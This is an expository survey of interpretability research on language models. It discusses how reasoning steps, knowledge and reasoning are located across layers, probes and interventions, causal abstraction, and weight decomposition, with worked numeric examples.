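In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first considered 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that 80 percent of continuations reach 19 and the rest reach 20 after a sentence proposing to check the size of the number, but that only 30 percent reach 19 with a different sentence in its place. The original sentence's importance would be 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. It would be zero if replacing the sentence didn't change the percentages.

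Sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty, including backtracking, scored higher for importance than sentences that carry out a calculation. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest. Both results can be right, because a calculation may supply the answer even if an earlier plan had made that calculation almost certain.

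To connect these effects to the network's internals, Bogdan and colleagues prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer, and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling for 19 of 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. They also identified *receiver heads*, attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, especially those stating plans, doubts or checks. Removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads.

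Resampling can still underestimate a sentence's importance because the model may write the same idea again later. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this by removing the idea each time it returns. It uses the number of removals needed as a measure of the idea's *resilience*, then compares answers from solutions in which the idea never appears. The problem resembles self-repair inside a forward pass, except that the replacement is visible in the text.

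In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) combined the two levels by calculating how strongly each written step influences later ones at each layer. In wrong solutions, the early layers depended too heavily on the step the model was currently writing, and the late layers lost their connection to earlier steps faster than in correct solutions. To counter these problems, the researchers guaranteed earlier context a minimum share of attention in the early layers. In the late layers, they averaged the vectors that attention heads could copy from one step and added a small multiple of this average to the first token of the next.

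The combined intervention improved accuracy on mathematics, science and coding in several models without retraining. This is evidence that the flow of information between steps matters. But an average over a whole step mixes the step's result with its wording and other content, so we can't tell from the improvement which part the model had been missing.

### The switch, the words and the computation

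To backtrack successfully in the binary-digits problem, the model would have to detect that 20 may be wrong, change its approach, write something like "Wait", and work out that the leading digit needs only three binary digits. The steering directions mainly locate the change of approach, while many of the SAE features respond to the words that accompany it. Resampling can find the sentence at which the answer changes, but it doesn't locate the change in any layer or direction.

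None of these experiments isolates how a model recognises a particular mistake. Adding a backtracking direction could make the model reconsider a correct step as readily as a wrong one. For a more direct test, similar to the bridge swaps in two-hop questions, researchers could replace the representation of one suspected error with that of another, leave the written text unchanged, and check whether the model goes back to the step that matches the new representation and corrects it.

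## Dividing the layers between knowledge and reasoning

Causal tracing placed the recall of facts about a subject mainly in early and middle MLP layers, while the result of a sum appeared in late ones. Researchers often generalise from such findings that early and middle layers hold facts and later layers reason. For example, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) use this division, though only as a rough frame of reference, in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*. When they skipped one layer at a time in a model that accepts both images and text, its performance on written mathematics problems depended mostly on the last third of the layers. Experiments on other models don't consistently support the division.

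### Removing one layer at a time

Researchers remove a layer by leaving out what it would have added to the residual stream, so the incoming vector passes unchanged to the next layer. If accuracy on a task falls sharply, the model needed that layer for the task.

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) used this method on several versions of Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Removing a critical layer reduced performance on mathematics benchmarks by 60 to 80 percent, while removing even the most important layer reduced performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, by only 10 to 30 percent. The paper concludes that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers. But the trivia results are evidence against the usual division, because no single layer, early or late, seems to hold most of the facts.

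Part of the contrast may come from the length of the answers. A trivia answer is usually a few tokens, while a written solution can take a hundred or more. Suppose that removing a layer gives each token a 1 percent chance of a mistake that makes the whole answer wrong. A two-token answer would still be correct 98 percent of the time, but a 100-token solution only 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). The layer would look far more important for mathematics even though removing it did the same damage to every token.

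Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* that which layers seem important depends heavily on how a model is scored. They removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. When they scored the models by the probabilities they gave the answer options, only the first few layers seemed important. When the models had to write an answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in performance. The questions were the same, so the difference can't be due to the knowledge they required.

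The table shows their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on other tasks.

| Task | Layers whose removal did most damage | Largest drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | Early | 30 points |
| Choosing the answer to a mathematics problem (MathQA) | Early and middle | 6 points |
| Finding the value paired with a given key | First few | 80 points |
| Writing out the solution to a word problem (GSM8K) | Early and middle | 60 points or more |

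MathQA and GSM8K both test mathematics, but the largest drop was about ten times as big on GSM8K, where the model had to write the solution. None of these tasks cleanly tests stored facts. In the retrieval task, the model finds the value for a key, which is a different skill from recalling where the Space Needle is.

Song and colleagues report in their abstract that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers. Their evidence comes mainly from Qwen3-8B, where removing layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by more than 50 points in the worst cases. But layer 6 is in the first fifth of that network. Layer 35 is the last layer, so no later layer can compensate for its loss, and the damage affects every token the model writes. In LLaMA-3.1-8B and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they found that the early and middle layers mattered most, with the deeper ones contributing "stabilization".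 Li, Li and Zhou also tested the effect of skipping single layers on GSM8K, but found that late layers mattered most. The location of "reasoning layers" therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

Swapping parts between models is less destructive than deleting them. Song and colleagues replaced the output projection matrix in the distilled model with the matching one from the original LLaMA, one layer at a time. This reduced accuracy on GSM8K by up to 6 points in early and middle layers and had little effect in later ones. When they made the replacements cumulatively, accuracy fell by up to 40 points after the first few layers. Some of this loss could come from combining matrices that had not been trained together. Still, the results don't support the idea that reasoning training mainly changes the late layers.

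### Disabling recall and reasoning separately

The evidence for a division would be stronger if disabling one set of components impaired recall but not reasoning, and disabling another set did the opposite. That would rule out the explanation that one task is more easily disrupted than the other.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They recorded activations at the last token of 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, then looked for layers, heads and neurons that behaved differently between the two sets. They disabled the ones they found and compared the results with those from disabling random components.

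| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random | −2% | −2% |

If these figures are changes in accuracy on the 30 prompts of each kind, 15 percent is between four and five prompts. One prompt is 3.3 percent, so a 2 percent change must be an average over repeated tests or come from some other measure. Even if the effects are real, a few unusual prompts could strongly influence them.

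The recall and reasoning prompts also differ in length, format and vocabulary. One recall prompt asks for the capital of France in 6 words. The matching reasoning prompt, at 17 words, states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model that already associates Paris with Europe could answer it from memory. Other reasoning prompts are linguistics puzzles, such as working out the grammar of Chickasaw from translated sentences. A component that responds to length, format or unfamiliar words could therefore appear to specialise in reasoning, which might help explain why 74 percent of attention heads responded more to one kind of task.

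The results also don't clearly show that recall comes before reasoning. Fartale and colleagues summarise layers 0–6 as mainly for recall and layers 17–27 as mainly for reasoning. But when they checked which layers showed a consistent preference across five divisions of the data, fifteen layers favoured recall, spread from layer 3 to layer 25. Three favoured reasoning, and two of those, layers 1 and 2, come before all the recall layers. The third is layer 18.

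The researchers can't have disabled all fifteen recall layers, because removing even one layer can do so much damage that the model would probably have lost far more than 15 percent of its recall. The effects must come from disabling a smaller set of components, so they don't show that whole layers specialise. In the abstract, the researchers say the pattern holds across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but they describe experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and leave LLaMA and Mistral to future work.

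### Comparing 24 benchmarks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, used a much broader set of tasks but did not intervene on the model. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the questions from 24 benchmarks and measured *attention entropy* and *sparsity* in every layer at the last token of each question. Attention entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one token and rises as it spreads more evenly. Sparsity is the share of numbers in the layer's output that are close to zero.

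The benchmarks' sparsity profiles differed in the lower layers, but not in a way that separated knowledge from reasoning. A logic benchmark and a test of common misconceptions both had among the highest values, mathematics was in the middle, and the lowest values included both knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

As a control, the researchers then added "Answer:" on a new line at the end of every question. The differences between benchmarks shrank, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.37 with the original, so the original profiles had partly reflected how the questions ended. Adjusting for question length changed the ranking much less, leaving a correlation of 0.92. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly with or without the added ending.

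The researchers also trained probes to predict the correct option of a multiple-choice question before the model generated any text. They used two benchmarks that mainly require knowledge (BioMixQA and SciQ) and two that mainly require reasoning (LogiQA and MathQA). On the knowledge benchmarks, the probes became more accurate through the middle and late layers of all three models. On the reasoning benchmarks, the probes for Llama and OLMo stayed about as accurate as always guessing the most common option, while those for Qwen improved somewhat.

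At first, the two groups of questions had different prompt templates, so the instructions could have caused the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each benchmark with both templates. On average across the models, the knowledge benchmarks kept their advantage.

This shows a difference in what a linear probe can read before the model answers, but it doesn't show that recall and reasoning happen in different layers. If a problem requires written steps, the answer may not exist anywhere in the network yet. The groups also overlap. In Qwen, the best probe beat the guessing score by 69 points on SciQ, 22 on BioMixQA and 18 on LogiQA, so BioMixQA was much closer to LogiQA than to SciQ.

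A knowledge benchmark may not measure recall alone. When Wang and colleagues removed the correct option from SciQ questions and made "none of the above" the right answer, accuracy fell sharply in all six models they tested this way. The models had relied partly on recognising the right option in the list. Wang and colleagues did not use patching, layer removal or causal tracing, and they describe their results as associations rather than evidence of causal mechanisms.

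### Teaching a model new things in chosen layers

Another approach is to restrict where a model can learn something new. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA fine-tuning, which replaces each weight matrix W with

new W = W + BA

Training changes only B and A. B has as many columns as A has rows, and this small number, the *rank*, limits how complex the change can be. The researchers trained these additions, called *adapters*, in eight early, eight middle or eight late layers, or in all 32. They used rank 32 for the eight-layer versions and rank 8 for the 32-layer version, so that each had about the same number of trainable parameters.

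One task was to learn 25 invented facts, such as "the capital of Norvessa is Lumo". Another was to learn 25 procedures, such as "a device is ready only after setup, activation and verification". *Acquisition* is accuracy on new and rephrased questions about what the model was taught. *Transfer* is accuracy in less familiar contexts. *Boundedness* is accuracy on similar-looking questions where the learned answer would be wrong, such as whether Norvessa's capital is Merin.

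| Task and measure | Early | Middle | Late | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, acquisition | 35% | 38% | 50% | 88% |
| Facts, transfer | 19% | 35% | 62% | 83% |
| Facts, boundedness | 37% | 46% | 56% | 33% |
| Procedures, acquisition | 72% | 78% | 56% | 82% |
| Procedures, transfer | 44% | 61% | 51% | 64% |
| Procedures, boundedness | 69% | 69% | 82% | 85% |

Among the restricted adapters, late layers were best for learning facts and middle layers were best for acquiring and transferring procedures, which is nearly the opposite of the usual division. The early adapters hardly transferred the facts, since their scores were little better than the 15 percent the model got right before learning any of them. The late adapter's high boundedness on procedures is partly misleading, because it also rejected 31 percent of rephrased descriptions of complete procedures.

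Spreading the same number of adapter parameters across all the layers worked far better for facts than concentrating them in any one region. The difference was much smaller for procedures. If facts were stored in one region, an adapter there should have come closer to the 88 percent achieved with all layers.

These results don't contradict causal tracing, because the best place to learn a fact may not be where a model normally recalls it. Tracing tests how a model with fixed weights recalls a fact it has already learned. Adapter training changes the chosen layers in whatever way makes the right answer more likely. A late adapter can use information about "Norvessa" and "capital" that the unchanged lower layers have already processed, and only has to turn it into "Lumo". An early adapter has to alter the representation of "Norvessa" so that the unchanged layers above it produce "Lumo".

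The second task is probably harder for ordinary training, although Hase and colleagues' results with ROME suggest it is possible in principle. ROME installs one fact at a time, whereas the adapter had to learn 25 facts about unfamiliar names from eight examples each. This explanation fits the results, but Ramnauth and Scassellati did not test it by tracing the new facts after training.

The experiment also shows that "knowledge" may be too broad a category. In another task, the model learned the meanings of invented words, such as "daxel" for bird. A word's meaning, like a country's capital, is an arbitrary association that the model has to memorise. Yet the model learned 94 percent of the meanings with early adapters and 76 percent with late ones, whereas it learned facts better with late adapters.

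In a five-model version of the experiment, late adapters transferred facts better than early ones in every model, and middle adapters transferred procedures better than early ones, though the advantage for procedures ranged from 1 to 32 points. Across all tasks and measures, the choice of model explained 34 percent of the variation in results, and the kind of task explained 25 percent. Ramnauth and Scassellati caution that their results show how the location of an update affects learning, and do not identify separate modules for facts and procedures.

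### Dividing the weights by curvature

Dividing the network by depth cannot separate narrow memories from general skills if a layer contains both. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead divided the weights within individual layers.

The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts text. *Curvature* describes how quickly the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. For a small change of size t from a point where the loss is lowest, the loss rises by about ½ct², where c is the curvature in that direction. A direction needed to reproduce a memorised passage can have high curvature for that passage and almost none for any other text.

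Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for one text in a thousand and zero for the rest, so its average curvature is only 0.05. A direction the model uses in every text, with a curvature of 2 each time, averages 2. Directions with low average curvature should therefore include those that store individual memories, while directions with high average curvature should belong to mechanisms that many texts share.

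Calculating the curvature exactly for billions of weights is impractical, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix W, it needs two summaries of how the model behaves on ordinary text. The matrix A records which incoming activations tend to occur together, much like the matrix C in ROME. The matrix G does the same for the gradients, which describe how the loss responds to changes in the layer's output. The method then has three steps:

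1. Find the main directions vⱼ of A and uᵢ of G, with their strengths μⱼ and λᵢ.
2. Divide W into components, one for each pair of directions, and estimate the curvature of each as λᵢμⱼ.
3. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

For example, if the strengths are 3 and 1 for G and 2 and 1 for A, the four components have curvatures of 6, 3, 2 and 1. To keep at least 60 percent of the total of 12, the researcher keeps the first two, which add up to 9.

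Merullo and colleagues kept 60 percent of the curvature in two MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model OLMo-2 7B. They then compared the edited model's scores with the original's.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
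| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The difference between questions with and without a source text suggests that the edit damaged recall more than the ability to understand and answer questions. Rare facts seemed to suffer most. Accuracy in naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent, while accuracy in naming a country's largest city hardly changed. The researchers ranked relations using data from another model as a rough proxy for their frequency in training, so this is weaker evidence about frequency than a direct count.

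Arithmetic was on the same side of the divide as memorised facts. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, correctly found 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and reached "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. This is a single example, and the edit changed other solutions more.

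Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that it may calculate them with precise mechanisms it rarely uses for anything else. Either explanation would give low average curvature, so we can't tell from the edit whether a model recalls or calculates an answer. The narrow arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found could fit the second explanation, since each rule applies to only some problems.

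The figures above 100 percent for logical reasoning should also be interpreted with care. In one example, the models had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". The original model answered "True" and the edited one answered "False", which is correct. But the edited model happened to reach the right answer through two mistakes. It grouped the expression wrongly, then evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. True-or-false tasks also make performance look robust when it is reported as a share of the original. A model that scored 60 percent before an edit would keep 83 percent of its performance even if it only guessed afterward.

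Separate measurements, made without changing any weights, give some support to the curvature account. Activations from memorised passages and simple arithmetic relied more on the low-curvature components than activations from logical tasks did. This matched the order in which the edit harmed the tasks.

Depth still matters to the method, because the researchers chose the three layers by testing where an edit best suppressed memorised text. Those layers are about three quarters of the way through the network, but editing them reduced factual recall and left most logical reasoning intact. The edit may have damaged the model's ability to extract facts rather than the stored facts themselves. In either case, factual recall in this model depends on weights well beyond the early and middle layers.

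## Whether the three methods describe one mechanism at different levels

Researchers have divided language models by layer, by feature, by direction and, in the curvature experiments, by components of the weights. For addition in Llama-3.1-8B, two of these descriptions are compatible, because neurons that follow narrow rules write positions on circles. Researchers disagree about whether this is typical. Some treat sites, features and directions as descriptions of one mechanism at different levels of detail. Others point out that the methods can locate the same knowledge in different places, or that so many explanations fit a network that none is clearly the right one.

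### Choosing what to intervene on

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the methods as different choices of *mediator*, an intermediate variable through which the input affects the output. Causal tracing uses subtraction to measure the indirect effect of restoring one state, and the same kind of subtraction works for a whole layer, a neuron or a position along a direction. The table gives the main advantages and drawbacks they describe.

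| Mediator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few enough to test every one | It mixes many properties, and changing it has side effects |
| Neuron | It is part of the model, and the list is finite | It often responds to several unrelated things |
| Attention head | It shows how information moves between tokens | It usually has several roles |
| Direction | It is often easier to interpret | There are infinitely many, and finding one usually takes extra training |
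| Subspace | It can capture a property spread over many neurons | Finding it takes a hypothesis, labelled data or a lot of computation |

On this view, a researcher could use tracing to narrow down the layers and then look for features or directions inside them. This approach worked well for function vectors, where patching identified the attention heads and the sum of their outputs was a direction that steered the model. Mueller and colleagues add that SAE training finds only correlations, so researchers need to intervene on a feature before they can call it a cause.

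Beckmann and Queloz also propose levels, but theirs are levels of understanding. In their account, a model has a concept when it forms a feature, grasps a fact when it connects features, and grasps a principle when it replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit. This could explain why SAEs suit concepts better than procedures. But Beckmann and Queloz also think models use simple and sophisticated mechanisms in parallel. If so, a feature and a circuit found for the same answer could belong to different computations.

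### When an account is true of a network

To call two descriptions levels of one mechanism, we need a condition for a simple account to be true of a complicated network. Geiger and colleagues developed one in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Roughly, changing a variable in the account must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the general form, which uses three maps between the network L and the simpler account H:

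τ(L(b, i)) = H(δ(b), ω(i))

Here L(b, i) is the state of the network when it runs on input b with intervention i. The map δ translates inputs, ω translates interventions, and τ translates the resulting states. The equation has to hold for every input and every intervention that the account covers.

Suppose the account is an algorithm that adds three numbers by first computing S = a + b and then outputting S + c. Two small networks each have two hidden units, p and q, and output p + q. In network A, p = a + b and q = c. In network B, p = a and q = b + c. Both networks always give the right total.

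The experimenter runs each of them on (1, 2, 3), but copies in one value from a run on (4, 5, 7).

| Value copied in | Output |
|---|---|
| Algorithm, S = 9 | 12 |
| Network A, p = 9 | 12 |
| Network B, p = 4 | 9 |
| Network B, q = 12 | 13 |

Network A matches the algorithm, and would do so for any other numbers. Neither unit of network B matches, so the algorithm isn't a true account of B even though B never makes a mistake. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a similar network that behaves perfectly but fails the condition under the alignment tested. A single successful swap isn't enough to establish a match, because if the second run had used (4, 5, 6), copying q into network B would have given 12 by coincidence.

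A true account of a network can leave out detail. *Causal Abstraction* divides simplification into three operations: ignoring a variable, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. For example, treating a layer's neurons as a single site merges variables, and counting all activations on one side of a threshold as "true" merges values. Accounts based on sites, features and directions would describe one mechanism at different levels if each were true and the coarser ones followed from the finer ones by these operations.

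Experiments rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps for which the network gives the output the account predicts. The tests of cities' countries and continents used the same idea. A score of 70 percent could mean that the account is roughly right for all inputs, or that it is exactly right for some and wrong for others.

### Readable early, effective late

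The methods appear to conflict when they find the same information at different depths. In *Encoding Without Influence*, Sharma and Le (2026) studied demographic information with SAE features, then measured its influence with patching, steering and ablation. Early layers represented the information strongly, but most of the measurable influence came from later layers.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found a similar gap for something the model had to infer. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning research, with roles ranging from high-school student to professor. The speakers never stated their credentials. They used a probe to predict the partner's level of expertise from the residual stream just before the model's next turn. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79 percent at layer 8 of 80 and fell to near chance (25 percent) by layer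 40. A classifier that used only surface features of the text reached 32 percent.

For pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise, they then added the difference in activations at one layer and measured how much of it reached the last layer:

effect = (patched − original) / (other − original)

Each term is a last-layer probe's confidence that the partner has the level of expertise from the other conversation. An effect of 1 means the change reached the last layer in full. The effect was 0.01 for patches at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40.

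The late effects may be less impressive than they look, because few layers remain after a late patch to undo it. After an early patch, attention could also bring the original information back from earlier turns. The probe used to measure the effect is an odd choice too, since probes at that depth could barely identify a partner's expertise. However, a check without a probe supported the main result. Early patches hardly changed the direction of the final activation, while later ones changed it a good deal. Okamoto and Sarti present the experiment as an initial demonstration on one model and a small synthetic dataset.

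*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compared more of the methods on the same subject. It used questions in four languages whose answers could follow either the facts in the prompt or a stereotype. In one, a grandson struggles with an app and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. Probes distinguished the factual from the stereotyped answer best at layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layers 21–23 in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The influence estimated by attribution patching peaked at the last layer in all three models, 36 to 53 percent of the model's depth after the probes' peak.

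However, this comparison almost guarantees a peak at the last layer, as does causal tracing at the last token. The layer where influence first became detectable is more informative. It was layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in the other two models, before the probes reached their peaks. In addition, the probe compared texts with different answers attached, averaged over all their tokens, while the patching compared different prompts. The experiment shows that the layer with the best probe isn't necessarily the one with the greatest influence, but it doesn't establish that models first represent stereotypes and only later use them.

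Of 139 Llama SAE features that had descriptions, 123 had one that matched the social category the researchers had used to select them, such as age or disability. But removing one of these features could increase or reduce the measured bias, so a matching description didn't predict the effect of removing the feature.

The gap doesn't appear everywhere, or always in the same order. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes for a way of writing associated with gender did best at layer 5 of 28, and patches in layers 0–7 changed the output most. This agreement is weak evidence for a particular site, though, because the effect at layer 22 was still more than 80 percent as large. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Patching the object tokens had strong effects in the middle layers, although probes read the count poorly from them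 there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same tokens, but the tokens had no effect.

The choice of probe can also create or remove a mismatch between probing and intervention results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied a distinction between visual and verbal representations in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. A probe that could use every dimension was 100 percent accurate at all 32 layers, so it could not narrow the distinction to particular layers. A probe restricted to one direction did well only in the first half of the network. It reached 100 percent at layer 5, where intervening along the same direction had the largest effect, but the probe alone could not have singled out that layer.

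None of this rules out a single mechanism. The residual stream can carry information through many layers before a component uses it, so an early probe and a late intervention may target the same signal. But the results do show that probe accuracy alone is not enough to choose where to intervene. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports an extreme case from in-context learning in Llama-3.2-3B. Probes identified the task perfectly at single positions in the prompt, but replacing the activation at one position never transferred the task, at any of the 28 layers. Hendel and colleagues had transferred tasks with a single state, so success seems to depend on the model, the task or the position.

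Methods can also point to the same place in a model but support different interpretations of what it represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* used distributed alignment search on models that had to check whether sums were correct, and found a subspace where interventions could turn wrong verdicts into right ones. On new examples, a probe could read the model's own verdict perfectly from this subspace, but not whether the sum was correct. So the subspace controls the verdict but does not represent arithmetic truth, even though the intervention alone made it look as if it did.

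### Many explanations for one network

Even a successful causal test may not identify a unique mechanism. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations. They found that many incompatible circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that more than one interpretation could fit a single circuit.

The adding example shows how this can happen. Network C keeps a, b and c in three separate units and adds all three at once. The experimenter again starts from (1, 2, 3), with (4, 5, 7) as the other input. To test the algorithm that computes a + b first, the experimenter raises a and b equally until their sum is 9. The state becomes (4, 5, 3) and the output is 12. To test the algorithm that computes b + c first, the experimenter raises b and c equally until their sum is 12. The state becomes (1, 5.5, 6.5) and the output is 13.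 Each result matches the tested algorithm's output, and the same holds for any numbers, but the network computes neither a + b nor b + c as a separate step.

Both interventions use ordinary directions, like those that distributed alignment search looks for. The problem gets worse if researchers also allow more complicated maps between the network and the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, some such map will fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. They also found such maps for language models with random weights, on the task of identifying who received a gift. The untrained models could not do the task, so the structure must have come from the maps. A sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from the activation, swap it, and find a new activation that produces the desired output.

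The usual remedy is to restrict the maps. A rotation followed by a swap can't do much calculation of its own, so its success is better evidence about the network. Researchers can also fit the map on some inputs and test it on others, which catches maps that have memorised the answers. These requirements rule out many false accounts, but more than one account can still meet them. Both accounts of network C, for example, use simple directions and work on all new inputs.

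To tell those accounts apart, researchers would have to examine how the rest of the network uses the supposed intermediate value. If a later component used only a + b, for example to compute whether that sum is even, that would be a reason to prefer the first algorithm. The experiments that swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and continents applied this kind of test to a real model. They can show that several computations use the same representation, although a different representation might pass the same test.

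### Decomposing the weights

Another way to narrow the choice is to start from the weights, which an account of activations can leave unexplained. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. They write all the weights of a network as a sum

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

and look for components that add up to the original weights, are each as simple as possible, and are needed for only a few inputs. The components can extend over several layers. An SAE, by contrast, divides the activations in one place and doesn't show which weights produced them.

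The matrix that stored the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower in three neurons is an example of what this might achieve. Its rows are (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). One could split it into the two matrices that went into it, one for each tower, or put each row into its own component. The whole matrix maps the key for the Space Needle, (1, 1, 1), to the output (4, 2).

| Component used alone | Output for the Space Needle | Squared distance from (4, 2) |
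|---|---|---|
| Space Needle matrix | (3, 3) | 2 |
| Eiffel Tower matrix | (1, −1) | 18 |
| First row | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Second row | (0, 2) | 16 |

If only one component may be active for each tower, the split by fact reproduces the output best. But the second row alone is enough to choose the right city for both towers, so a method that had to preserve only the answers could lead to the split by row instead. Researchers who work with weights still have to decide what an explanation should preserve.

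Braun and colleagues tested the method on small artificial networks whose structure they already knew. In 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced *stochastic parameter decomposition*, a successor that works on somewhat larger networks. Christensen and Riggs then adapted it to transformers. They recovered the expected two steps in a toy model that copies repeated patterns, and in GPT-2 small they found components associated with concepts such as golf and basketball. These results show that the approach can run on a small language model, but finding a component for basketball falls short of identifying the weights that link one particular athlete to the sport. The choice of components also has the same uniqueness problem as in other methods.

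### Evidence that two methods found the same thing

Similar labels are weak evidence that a site, a feature and a direction belong to one mechanism. Better evidence would be a prediction from one method that another confirms. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing could predict where edits would work, and found that it added almost nothing to the prediction. Feucht and colleagues had more success with arithmetic, where the periods of neurons correctly predicted which planes the neurons write to.

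Researchers can also intervene with both methods at once. Suppose that removing an SAE feature lowers the logit of "Seattle" by 3, and removing a direction also lowers it by 3. If removing both lowers it by 6, they probably make separate contributions. If removing both still lowers it by only 3, they may be the same thing or successive steps on one path. For instance, removing either the Dallas features or the Texas features would block the path through Texas, and removing both would have no further effect. To tell these cases apart, researchers can remove the earlier item while holding the later one at its normal value. If they are successive steps, the effect should disappear. Self-repair can distort these numbers, so the test would need to include later components that might compensate.

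Gurnee and colleagues came close to such a test with two-hop questions. They computed directions from examples of each bridge, or intermediate answer, and split each direction into a part that a few Jacobian directions could reproduce and a remainder. The reproducible part had most of the effect on the model's final answer, so the two methods had found largely the same causal signal.

Shared failures can be further evidence that two methods depend on the same representation. The supervised methods, for example, all struggled with the same pairs of city attributes. If two methods each succeed on 70 percent of facts and their failures are unrelated, both should fail on about 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). If they depend on the same representation, both could fail on as many as 30 percent. However, some facts may be harder for the model to recall, which would make unrelated methods fail together, so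 researchers should compare facts that the model answers with similar confidence.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues applied probes, patching and SAE features to the same stereotypes, but did not remove a probe's direction and an SAE feature together or check whether the two failed on the same questions. For the Space Needle, a full comparison would start with the state at "le" that tracing identifies. Researchers would look for features and a direction for Seattle in that state, then test whether swapping either one still changes the city the model names when the other is held fixed.
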